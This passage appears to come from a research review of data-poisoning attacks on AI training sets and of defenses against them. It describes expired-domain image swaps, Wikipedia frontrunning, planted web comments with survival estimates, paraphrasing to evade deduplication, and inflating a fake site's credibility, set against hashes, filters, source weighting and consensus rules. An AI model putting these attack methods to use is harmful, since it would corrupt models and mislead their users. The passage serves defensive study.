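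Most images of a rare subject may come from one website. Suppose that a restaurant's own site hosts 40 of the 50 listed images of it. If the restaurant closes and its domain expires, an attacker who buys the domain can replace all 40, for a local poison share of 80%. Each false image would still have a caption that names the restaurant.

Split-view poisoning can be countered with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. The maintainers publish a hash of each image along with its address, and the download software discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the poisoning as long as the maintainers computed the hashes before the attack, but it also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed. Carlini and colleagues checked Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018, against a new download in 2023. About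 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

At that rate, the check would reject all 40 false images of the restaurant and about six of the ten genuine ones. The remaining four would be better training data than the original 50, but they may be too few to learn from. A common concept would still have thousands of images after losing the same fraction.

A perceptual hash, designed to stay the same when an image changes slightly, would reject fewer legitimate images. Carlini and colleagues advise against it because attackers can design images to fool it. Nightshade's images suggest how much an image can harm a model while looking unchanged.

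Six of the datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Checking the hashes is optional for LAION-400M, which the team attributes to many users preferring an accurate model to a secure one. A matching hash shows only that an image is the one the maintainers recorded, so an image that was already false when they found it still passes.

### Edits timed just before a snapshot

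Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term *frontrunning* for deliberately timing an edit so that a snapshot captures it.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that Wikipedia's snapshot process copied English articles twice a month, in order of ID number and at a steady pace, so the time it would reach a given article was usually predictable to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, and without making any edits, the paper estimated that an attacker could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages studied was 8.2% and the highest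 was 25.3%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have shorter and more predictable snapshots.

They propose two defenses. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that the attacker would have to keep a false edit live for much of that time. If editors take a time Δ to revert an edit and the snapshot takes a time *T*, the protected share of articles is

1 − Δ/T

With an average Δ of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, this comes to about 89.5%. The other option is to hold each copied article for a day before release and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

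Neither defense is a large burden. Randomizing the order slows the snapshot, while a hold makes it a day older and requires moderators whom Wikipedia trusts. Randomizing also relies on attackers not using new accounts to restore their edits after each reversion.

But these percentages are averages over articles, and Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers could pick less active articles or languages with fewer moderators. If editors take 12 hours to notice a false edit to an obscure article, the formula gives 50% protection, and none if they take more than a day. The 90% figure is also based only on edits that somebody eventually reverted. It leaves out false sentences that nobody noticed, which are probably most common in articles that few people read.

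The defense also covers a small part of the training data. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo models, while Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for it. Carlini and colleagues note that a general web crawl has no trusted original version to compare with and no moderator to revert a bad change. Honest owners also rewrite their pages completely, so a large change is not suspicious in itself.

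### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can get text into that crawl without owning a website, by posting comments on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach a training set, using an analysis that they call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first term is the chance that a page accepts outside text. In a scan of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release, 3.4% had comments.

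The second term is the chance that the text extraction software keeps the comment. To measure it without posting on real websites, the researchers took saved copies of pages and replaced existing comments with planted ones, which averaged about 38 words. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The third term is the chance that the page then gets through the Olmo team's filters. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the simple rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Together that is 5.5%. (Adding deduplication did not change the result.) The whole product is

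0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. For 250 planted documents to survive, enough for the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

The attack is easier than that number implies, because nearly all of the 190,000 pages have no comments and software can skip them. The attacker only has to post on the pages that have comments, which takes about 6,300 comments (250/(0.719 × 0.055)).

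The estimate could still overstate how easy the attack is, because the researchers counted a page as "injectable" whenever they found comments on it. In a separate count, 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would still need about 6,300 comments but would have to search about 820,000 pages to place them. Moderators and spam filters would delete some comments, and the crawler might not return to every page. The researchers also caution that other developers' crawlers and filters may differ from the ones they studied.

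Filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. Removing honest and planted text at about the same rate does little to change the local poison share. Suppose a clinic has 50 honest documents and 250 planted ones, which survive at rates of 7.2% and 5.5%. About 4 honest documents and 14 planted ones remain, and the planted share falls from 83% to 79%. An attacker who wants 250 planted documents to survive can post more of them.

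The filters often fail to remove planted comments because they score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes the score of a long article. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often, probably because the wording had little influence on a page's score.

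Quality filters can catch poison that doesn't look like prose. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoned text optimized for its effect on a model, with no attempt to make it look natural. A standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. But an attacker can use ordinary sentences to spread a false claim about a clinic.

Graf and colleagues found no way for an attacker to poison training data through ordinary web advertisements. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because ads load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most of the ads appeared in frames from other sites, which the crawler could not read as part of the page, and none of the readable text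 came from an advertiser. This protection is a side effect of how websites isolate advertising, and it covers rare and common subjects equally. They did not test sponsored articles or other advertising that a site's owner publishes as part of the page.

### Rewriting documents with a model

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This could also keep planted text out of the training set, since the rewriting model might drop text that looks out of place. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that contained planted comments and had already passed the filters. They split each page into paragraphs and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

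| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Harmful content | 300 | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

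Rewriting therefore looks like a useful defense against backdoors that depend on an odd string of letters, but a weak one against belief manipulation, because rewriting is supposed to preserve a text's meaning, including any planted claim. If rewriting removed a third of the planted claims, an attacker who needs 250 to survive would have to plant about 9,700 comments instead of about 6,300.

Even losing a third of the claims may not help the target. The researchers did not measure how many honest claims survived the same treatment. If the model also drops a third of the true statements about a clinic, the local poison share stays the same and the clean count falls. A paraphrase might leave out a passing mention of a small clinic in an article about something else, but this is a guess. Researchers could test this by planting true and false statements about obscure subjects in the same pages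 and comparing how many of each survive.

Rewriting a paragraph can also remove evidence of whether its content came from the article or from a comment underneath, so a developer who wants to know this later has to record the source before rewriting.

### Proposed checks for web crawls

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to the data pipeline. These are proposals, and they did not test any of them.

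One option is to treat comments separately from the main text of a page, by deleting them or filtering them more strictly. Deleting all comments would close the route that HALFLIFE measures, if the software detects them reliably. This would remove little of the honest text about a famous company, but for a discontinued camera lens or a rare disease, comments from owners or patients may be a large part of that text.

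A cruder option is to flag pages with open submission forms or give them less weight, which penalizes an article for the form underneath it. Most pages with comments run on WordPress, which many small organizations use for their websites, so the rule could easily count against a clinic's own site and miss a false page that has no comment form.

The last proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. A new comment under a ten-year-old article may warrant closer inspection, but people do comment on old articles, and a patient attacker can post well before the relevant crawl. The Olmo pipeline currently does nearly the opposite by keeping the most recently crawled page in each cluster of near-duplicates. If copies with and without a planted comment fall into the same cluster, the pipeline will probably keep the one with the comment.

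Website owners could also require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and remove repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could have a wide effect. But an AI developer can't impose such a change, and the owner of an abandoned blog has little reason to adopt it.

### Official guidance and signed records

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends many of the same measures. It advises organizations to keep a signed, append-only record of where their data came from and of every later change, so that nobody can alter old entries without detection. It also recommends hashes for datasets like LAION and randomized or delayed snapshots for sites like Wikipedia, citing Carlini and colleagues.

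Its advice on web crawls is much less definite. It acknowledges that a crawl has no original version to hash and suggests relying on agreement among many websites. It advises organizations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. For developers who train large models on the web, it calls filtering false and malicious data a "best-effort endeavor" and says prescribing precise methods is not yet practical.

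The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) also explains that hashes and digital signatures can show that data matches what the source published, but can't reveal changes made before publication. It describes fuller tracking of a dataset's history as still in development. In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued an expanded edition with agencies from seven other countries.

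*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes making such records easier to verify by having developers sign statements about which datasets, code and settings produced a model, and tie those statements to the exact model file. A buyer could then confirm that the developer used a particular version of a dataset and that nobody had swapped the model afterwards. An investigator who later found poison in that dataset could identify the affected models. But signing doesn't detect poison, so a developer could sign an accurate statement about a dataset that contained 250 false pages about a clinic.

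The same limit applies to *content credentials*, signed information about who made an image or video and how they edited it. According to the NSA guidance, credentials alone don't show whether the content is true. They could help with an obscure subject if the clinic signed its photographs and the developer knew the clinic's signature, but keeping a list of genuine signatures for every small business would be a large task.

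The Olmo team has documented its pipeline in enough detail for outsiders to test it, which also lets attackers run the same filters on their own text before they publish it. The filters work mainly on whole documents and don't separate an article from the comments beneath it. Graf and colleagues describe this as typical of current data pipelines.

### New pages about obscure subjects

Suppose someone registers a few domains and publishes 250 pages falsely claiming that a clinic has lost its license. Hash checks don't catch the pages, because they were false from the start and haven't changed. The attack doesn't depend on the timing of a Wikipedia snapshot, and removing comments has no effect because the false claim is in the main text. A comparison between crawls finds no earlier version of the pages. A developer could exclude every page without a history, but that would also exclude honest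 pages about a clinic that opened last month.

HALFLIFE does not estimate how many of these pages would reach the training set. The attacker controls everything on the page, so revising it until it passes the public filters would probably work better than revising short comments did. The main uncertainty is whether the crawler would find the new sites, since HALFLIFE started from pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

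Only a list of approved sources would clearly stop these pages. The NSA guidance similarly recommends that organizations use only authoritative sources where possible. Such a list might leave thousands of news reports and reference articles about a well-known company. But perhaps only three of the clinic's 50 honest pages are on approved sites, and the rest are on its own website, in local directories and on a neighborhood blog. The list would block 47 honest pages along with all 250 false ones. An attacker who then got three false comments onto approved sites would supply half of what the model learns about the clinic.

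## Weighting sources and requiring independent agreement

A list of approved sources either admits or excludes each site. A developer who knows where every page came from can instead admit a page but limit its influence, by sampling it less often during training or by multiplying its contribution to the model's loss by a weight below one. The local poison share is then weighted, so a page with a weight of 0.1 counts as a tenth of a page.

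Suppose a clinic has 6 honest pages on 4 sites: 3 on its own website and 1 each on a regional newspaper's website, a business directory and a neighborhood blog. An attacker publishes 200 pages about the clinic on 2 new sites, 100 on each. All 206 pages name the clinic's owner, and the planted ones all give the same wrong name. With no defense, the local poison share is 200/206, or 97.1%.

### Three rules for one clinic

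The developer could give every site a fixed weight, such as 1 for sites it recognizes and 0.1 for the rest. It would probably recognize the newspaper but not the other three honest sites, so the honest pages would count as 1.5 pages and the planted ones as 20. That lowers the planted share only to 93.0%. If the developer recognized all four honest sites, the planted share would still be 76.9%, and unknown sites would need a weight of 0.03 to bring it down to half.

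Any particular set of weights is also hard to justify. Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". A site's weight applies to everything on it, so three planted comments on the newspaper's site could count as much as 30 pages on unknown sites.

A second rule limits how much one site can contribute per concept. With a cap of one page per site, 4 honest pages and 2 planted ones about the clinic remain, and the poison share falls to 33.3%. The developer could instead keep the extra pages and divide a total weight of one among all of a site's pages about the clinic, which gives the same poison share.

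The strictest rule is to accept a claim only if it appears on several independent sites. If the developer requires three, the correct owner's name is accepted because it appears on four sites, and the false name is rejected because it appears on two, so the poison share is zero.

Now suppose that the attacker spreads the same 200 pages over 100 sites, two on each.

| Rule | Planted pages on 2 sites | Planted pages on 100 sites |
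|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Fixed weights (1 for the newspaper, 0.1 for other sites) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| At most one page per site | 33.3% | 96.2% |
| Agreement of at least three sites | 0% | 97.1% |

The two rules that worked best against 2 sites do almost nothing against 100. Combining the cap with the fixed weights does a little better, leaving the attacker with a share of 88.5%. A looser cap of two pages per site slightly raises the attacker's share, to 97.6%, because it removes one of the clinic's own pages and none of the planted ones.

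What the cap does achieve is to make the attacker pay for sites instead of pages. Four sites are enough to match the clinic's honest ones. A company with 100,000 honest pages on 3,000 sites would take 3,000 planted sites to match, so the same rule is a serious obstacle there. (It isn't free for the company either. With 100 planted sites, the cap raises the poison share from 0.2% to 3.2%, because it discards far more honest pages than planted ones.)

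The effect of a per-site cap also depends on what counts as one site. Many blogs share a hosting company's domain name, so a cap per registered domain would treat thousands of unrelated writers as a single source. If every subdomain counts separately, an attacker who owns one domain can create as many "sites" as they need. Legitimate information can also be concentrated on one site. An enthusiasts' forum might hold 40 of the 45 useful pages about a discontinued camera lens, and a cap of one page per site would reduce those 40 to one.

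Both the cap and the agreement rule need software that identifies which entity each page is about. For the agreement rule, the software must also identify what the page claims.

### The cost of requiring agreement

Carlini and colleagues suggest but do not test a consensus rule for crawls such as Common Crawl. A developer could trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. They note that this raises the same consensus problems as distributed systems like blockchains. They leave solutions to future work, adding that any solution requires knowing how the training process uses the content and resolves conflicts in it.

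In an open system, one person can pose as many participants, so counting participants is of little use unless each one takes substantial resources to create. Blockchains typically address this by requiring computing power or money for each vote. A website costs very little, and a reader can't tell from the page that its owner has 99 others.

For images, the rule would also favor copies over independent photographs. If twenty customers photograph a small restaurant, their pictures and captions will all differ, so no image-caption pair will appear twice. The pairs that appear on many sites are mostly copies, such as press photographs and stock images. A developer could count matching subjects instead of matching files, but would then have to decide whether two different photographs show the same building.

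Honest sites also often agree because they copy each other. The business directory may have taken the owner's name from the clinic's website, and the newspaper may have taken it from the directory. If only the blogger found it separately, the name has two independent sources, and a strict test of independence would reject it even though it is correct. An attacker can also paraphrase a false claim so that each copy looks original. Detecting when many sites have started to publish similar content requires a separate defense, without which the consensus rule can count copies as independent sources.

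The rule is hardest to satisfy when there are few honest sources, because each source covers only some of the facts. If each of the clinic's four honest sites independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact about the clinic, a two-site rule keeps 46% of the facts that appear on at least one site, and a three-site rule keeps 11%. With 100 honest sites, either rule would keep practically all. The attacker's sites all repeat the chosen claim, so three of them always satisfy a three-site rule.

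A rule requiring independent agreement leaves the model worse off than no rule when it rejects a true fact but accepts a false one. If only a clinic's own website and a directory mention its license, a rule that requires three sites to agree deletes both mentions. An attacker with three sites then supplies everything the model learns about the license.

Many of the most valuable facts about a rare subject have only one source. The first description of a rare disease has one source until other doctors repeat it, and a clinic's change of hours may appear only on its own website. Exempting primary sources from the requirement for independent agreement would help, since a clinic is a good authority on its own opening hours, though a less reliable one on complaints against it. But an attacker can imitate the clinic's website, so the developer would need to know which site really belongs to the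 clinic.

A softer rule could reduce the weight of uncorroborated claims instead of deleting them. If claims made by fewer than three sites had a weight of 0.2, the original 200 pages on 2 sites would count as 40, for a share of 87%. Adding the cap of one page per site would lower the share to 9%. This combination keeps facts from a single site in the training data, though with less weight, but the attacker can still defeat it by adding a third site and then a few more.

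### Estimating reliability and truth together

All these rules require the developer to decide in advance how trustworthy each site is. *Truth discovery*, a family of algorithms from database research, estimates this from the data. A site is reliable if its claims are mostly true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sites make it. The algorithm starts with an initial guess for one, uses it to calculate the other, and then repeatedly updates each from the other. Google researchers described one such method, Knowledge-Based Trust, in 2015. They designed it to rate web sources by the accuracy of their facts, not to clean training data for generative models.

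A simple version for yes-or-no claims starts with an estimated accuracy *A(s)* for each site *s* and turns it into a voting weight:

w(s) = ln( A(s) / (1 − A(s)) )

A site with an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and gets a weight of zero. For each claim *x*, the algorithm adds the weights of the sites that assert it and subtracts the weights of those that deny it. The total, *L(x)*, gives the probability that the claim is true:

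P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L(x)))

The algorithm then updates each site's accuracy to the average probability of its claims and repeats these steps until the values converge. The formulas assume that a claim is equally likely to be true or false before considering which sites make it, and that sites make mistakes independently.

So far, this method amounts to a majority vote. In the clinic example, if every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, each has a weight of 1.39. With four honest sites against two planted ones, the correct owner's name gets a total of 2.77 and a probability of 94%. With 100 planted sites, the total is about −133, and the algorithm gives the false name a probability of nearly 100%. If the sites discuss only the clinic, the next round makes the problem worse by lowering the honest sites' estimated accuracy.

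The method becomes useful when sites have a record on other subjects. Suppose the newspaper has made hundreds of checkable claims, 90% of them correct, and every site without a record starts at 0.5. The 100 planted sites then have no weight, and neither do the clinic's website, the directory and the blog. Only the newspaper's claim counts, so the correct name gets a probability of 90%. Unlike the rules in the table, this method can use the plentiful evidence about well-covered subjects to settle a dispute about a rare concept.

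But an attacker can also build a good record by copying true statements. Copying 99 of them from an encyclopedia gives a planted site an accuracy of 0.99 and a weight of 4.6, compared with 2.2 for the newspaper. If the site then gives the wrong owner, the probability of the correct name falls to about 8%. The next round raises the site's rating, because the algorithm now counts its claim about the clinic as correct. The developer could limit the weight a site gets from a good record, or reward only claims that are hard to copy, but a limit mostly brings back the problem of counting sites.

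The other weakness is coverage. If no site with a track record mentions the clinic's owner, the algorithm has no evidence and returns 50%. It also needs software to extract claims from prose, and an extraction error can look the same as a false statement by the site. One misread sentence hardly matters for a company covered by 3,000 sites, but it could reverse the result for a clinic whose only credible source mentions the fact once.

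### Source labels in pretraining

A language model might learn which sources are reliable without a separate algorithm, if the training data shows where each document came from. Standard pretraining usually discards this information. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added it back with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model learns to predict the document but not the domain name. The last 10% omits the domain names, so that the model also works on prompts without them. When the researchers kept the domain names throughout training, the average score on tests without them fell from 56.7 to 50.3.

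In the main experiment, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 over ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. The team ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but saw gains at four model sizes and on three datasets.

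The labels also change how the trained model behaves. On a test of common-sense questions, the same model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. Training had evidently linked the two addresses to different kinds of text.

This does not yet show that the model learns which sources to trust. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well (56.7), so the benefit comes from marking which documents belong together, not from the meaning of the name. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or that it may only organize the data better without learning the quality of each group. Only the first would protect against poisoning, and they did not test what happens when sources contradict each other.

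The sources that matter to a rare concept also give a model few documents to learn from. In the dataset that Gao and colleagues used, the 2% of domains with more than about 100 documents each supplied 65% of the text. A small clinic's website and a neighborhood blog belong to the other 98%. Labelling smaller domains did help, because the average score fell to 56.4 when the team labelled only the top 0.2% of domains and marked the rest "unknown". But the team measured this gain on general tests, and a model can hardly learn how reliable a blog is from a dozen posts that no other source confirms.

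An attacker with two sites of 100 pages each might be easier for such a model to isolate than one with 100 sites of two pages each, because each site's label would cover more pages, though this is a guess. The unlabelled final stage is another gap, because planted pages in that tenth of the data have no label to distinguish them from other pages.

### Learning which source is right

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested how a language model handles conflicting sources. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews, then asked the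 model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting accounts.

| How often TechNews was right | How often the model repeated TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned each outlet's record from some chatbots and applied it to others. It chose TechNews nearly every time, even when TechNews had a 75% record. When neither outlet was better, its choices were much closer to even, as they should be.

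The test measured only whether the model could recall the right description. Early experiments that required it to act on the description, for example by answering in German, were inconclusive. The setting was also unusually favorable, with two sources, a clear label on every description, and 40 cases in which other text confirmed one side. The outlets supplied equal amounts of text about each chatbot, whereas the clinic's attacker has 33 pages for every honest one.

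A model might use a source's record while learning new facts, or only when choosing between accounts it already has. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities by fine-tuning in two stages. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings. Short definitions said which person each string stood for, and each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers about the person, and those with the other tag never did. The second stage added correct definitions of new strings under both tags, with no questions to confirm them.

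A model with 2.8 billion parameters then answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The result held across 20 runs, and the researchers describe the differences as "small but significant". They call the effect *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text without being designed to. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It was weaker with larger batches, where each training step averages over more documents. This could matter for pretraining, which uses very large batches, but general performance also declined with batch size, so the cause is hard to isolate.

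In one test, which asked for the name behind each string, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the tag it had learned to treat as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. But if unfamiliar sources are fully trusted from the start, an attacker's best move is to register a new domain.

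When the trusted tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with that tag than on true ones with the distrusted tag, even though the question-and-answer pairs contradicted the false ones. A planted comment on a trusted newspaper's site could therefore do more damage to a model that has learned source reliability than to one that hasn't. The researchers warn that widespread claims that seem to support one another, such as conspiracy theories, could easily poison a model that learns this way. The experiments used only toy datasets, and the researchers propose trying real training data next.

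### Credible sources against repeated claims

More recent studies give reason to doubt that models use what they have learned about sources. These studies put the conflicting documents in the prompt instead of the training data, so they show how a trained model uses conflicting documents but don't test how a model learns from them.

For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan and fan fiction. Each document carried a web address or was marked "unknown source". The instructions told the model to disregard untrustworthy documents. In one task, the only relevant document came from an untrustworthy source, so the model should have declined to answer. In another, a reliable document contradicted the untrustworthy one. The table gives the range of error rates across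 three kinds of bad source (4chan, fan fiction and unknown), with 600 questions for most combinations.

| Model | Only a bad source | Bad source contradicts a reliable one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5–96.2% | 18.2–43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3–99.8% | 10.2–28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3–71.3% | 2.7–16.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.8–99.7% | 1.3–7.2% |
| o3 | 99.2–100% | 1.3–27.7% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most of the tested models ignored a bad source when a good one contradicted it, but repeated it almost every time when nothing did. This gap matters because a rare subject is much more likely to have no reliable document on the disputed point.

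All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately, so the problem is that they don't apply that judgment. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that this is partly because models are pretrained on text without source information, and propose source labels like those in MeCo as a possible remedy.

Their test never gave the bad source more documents than the good one, but *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) did. The study showed 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the headquarters of an invented company, and measured how much the models' answers shifted when each table named a source. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without. Most ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users.

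Repetition reversed that ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model favored the social media version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When two different users each had a separate table, the shift was 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government's version. The number of copies mattered far more than the number of people behind them, and a consensus rule needs nearly the opposite.

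Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining a credibility prompt with fine-tuning worked better. The fine-tuning trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. When the repeated table had no source, the combination cut the shift against the government from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government over an unattributed table. The combination also worked for kinds of source absent from the fine-tuning data. However, it was tested with only one extra copy, and the clinic's attacker has 200 pages against 6.

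We don't know whether repetition also defeats source labels during training. Krestnikov found that models trained without labels favoured the more frequent account when the competing accounts were coherent, but none of these studies trained a model on labelled sources while one side published far more than the other. A useful experiment would pretrain models with and without domain labels, plant 200 false pages about each of several hundred obscure subjects, and vary the number of planted sites from 2 to 100. It should also vary whether any honest site has an established record on other subjects, since both truth discovery and the chatbot experiment suggest that one such site could make a large difference.

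## Removing duplicates and near-duplicates

Models tend to favor whatever appears most often in their training data, so a developer can try removing repeated text before training. Most large pipelines already do this, because duplicates waste computation and models are more likely to memorize repeated text. After deduplication, an attacker who publishes the same false page 250 times gains little more than by publishing it once. Deduplication is much less effective against 250 pages that make the same claim in different words, and it can remove legitimate pages about an obscure subject.

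### How software finds copies

The simplest method is exact hashing, which computes a hash of each document's text and keeps one document for each hash. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's developers started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents after this step. But exact hashing misses near-duplicates, such as a copy with a new date at the top.

MinHash finds documents that share most of their text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes its use on FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, called 5-grams. The overlap *s* between two documents is the number of distinct 5-grams that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. Calculating *s* for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash compares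 short signatures of the documents instead.

The software makes a signature by using a hash function to turn each 5-gram into a number and recording the smallest number for each document. Every distinct 5-gram in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two records match only if that 5-gram is in both documents. The chance of a match is therefore *s*. The FineWeb team repeated this with 112 hash functions and split the results into 14 buckets of 8. They treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one bucket.

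With *r* numbers in each of *b* buckets, the chance that all the numbers in one bucket match is *s* to the power *r*. The chance that at least one bucket matches is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For *r* = 8 and *b* = 14, this gives:

| Overlap between two documents | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.96% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.9% |

The FineWeb team chose these settings to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. Light editing can bring a copy well below that level, because each changed word alters up to five 5-grams. If someone changes one word in twenty at random, the copy's similarity to the original falls to about 63% and the chance of a match to 30%. Changes to punctuation, capitalization or accents are less useful to an attacker, because the process described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) removes these differences before comparing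 documents.

More hash functions make the cutoff sharper. With 450 buckets of 20, the chance of a match is still 76% at an overlap of 0.75, but it drops from 5% to 0.04% at 0.5. Fewer unrelated documents then match, but more of the loosely rewritten copies go undetected.

Beam's developers use MinHash only to propose pairs of likely duplicates. They then check most of these pairs by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They skip this check for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, accepting some false positives for speed. Near-duplicate removal cut the English and technical web data by 52.6%, from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion.

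Neither method reliably recognizes a paraphrase. Semantic deduplication tries to, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a document or image so that similar content gets similar numbers. It treats two items as duplicates if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used a popular image tool whose default threshold is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. They estimate that developers are unlikely to set the threshold below 0.8, because that would remove too many images that aren't duplicates.

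The threshold is hard to set for a rare subject because accurate pages about one clinic also resemble each other. A setting loose enough to merge 250 differently worded false pages might also merge the accurate ones. It might even merge accurate pages with false ones, since "the clinic has kept its license" and "the clinic has lost its license" differ by one word. If the clinic had 10 accurate pages and all 260 fell into one cluster, keeping one page at random would preserve a false one 96% of the time.

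Semantic deduplication may work better against poisoned images like Nightshade's. If the pixel changes in these images also mislead the embedding model used for deduplication, the model might place the images close together, though this is a guess.

### Ten honest pages and 250 planted ones

Suppose the clinic's 10 legitimate pages all have different text. Before deduplication, the local poison share is 250/260, or 96.2%. The number of planted pages that MinHash removes depends on how the attacker wrote them.

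| Planted pages | Left after deduplication | Local poison share |
|---|---|---|
| 250 identical copies | 1 | 9.1% |
| 20 different texts, each with 12 or 13 close copies | 20 | 66.7% |
| 250 pages with two thirds of their text in common | about 145 | about 94% |
| 250 separately worded pages | 250 | 96.2% |

Removing duplicates is one of the few defenses that help a rare concept as much as a common one, provided the poisoned pages are identical. It reduces *p* to 1 and requires no information about the clinic. But an attacker can have a language model write 250 versions of a page almost as easily as copying it.

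Any two pages in the third row overlap by only 50%, so they have a 5% chance of matching. But each page has 249 others it could match, and FineWeb's clusters are transitive, so if A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and B don't match each other. A page will usually join a cluster if all 8 numbers in some bucket come from the shared passage, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − (2/3)^8)^14, or about 43%. A little over 100 of the 250 pages would therefore collapse into one or a few. MinHash works somewhat better against a large set of pages built from a template than the chance for a single pair suggests, but most of the planted pages still survive.

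### Tests against poisoned data

Graf and colleagues found that document-level deduplication did not affect how many planted comments survived, probably because it compares whole documents and the comments were on different pages. Two 600-word pages that share only a 38-word comment have an overlap of 3% and practically no chance of matching. Even for two 100-word pages, the chance is below 0.01%.

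Software that looks for repeated passages instead of repeated documents might catch a comment pasted word for word, if its minimum match length is short enough. It would also remove a standard description of the clinic that ten directories had copied from each other.

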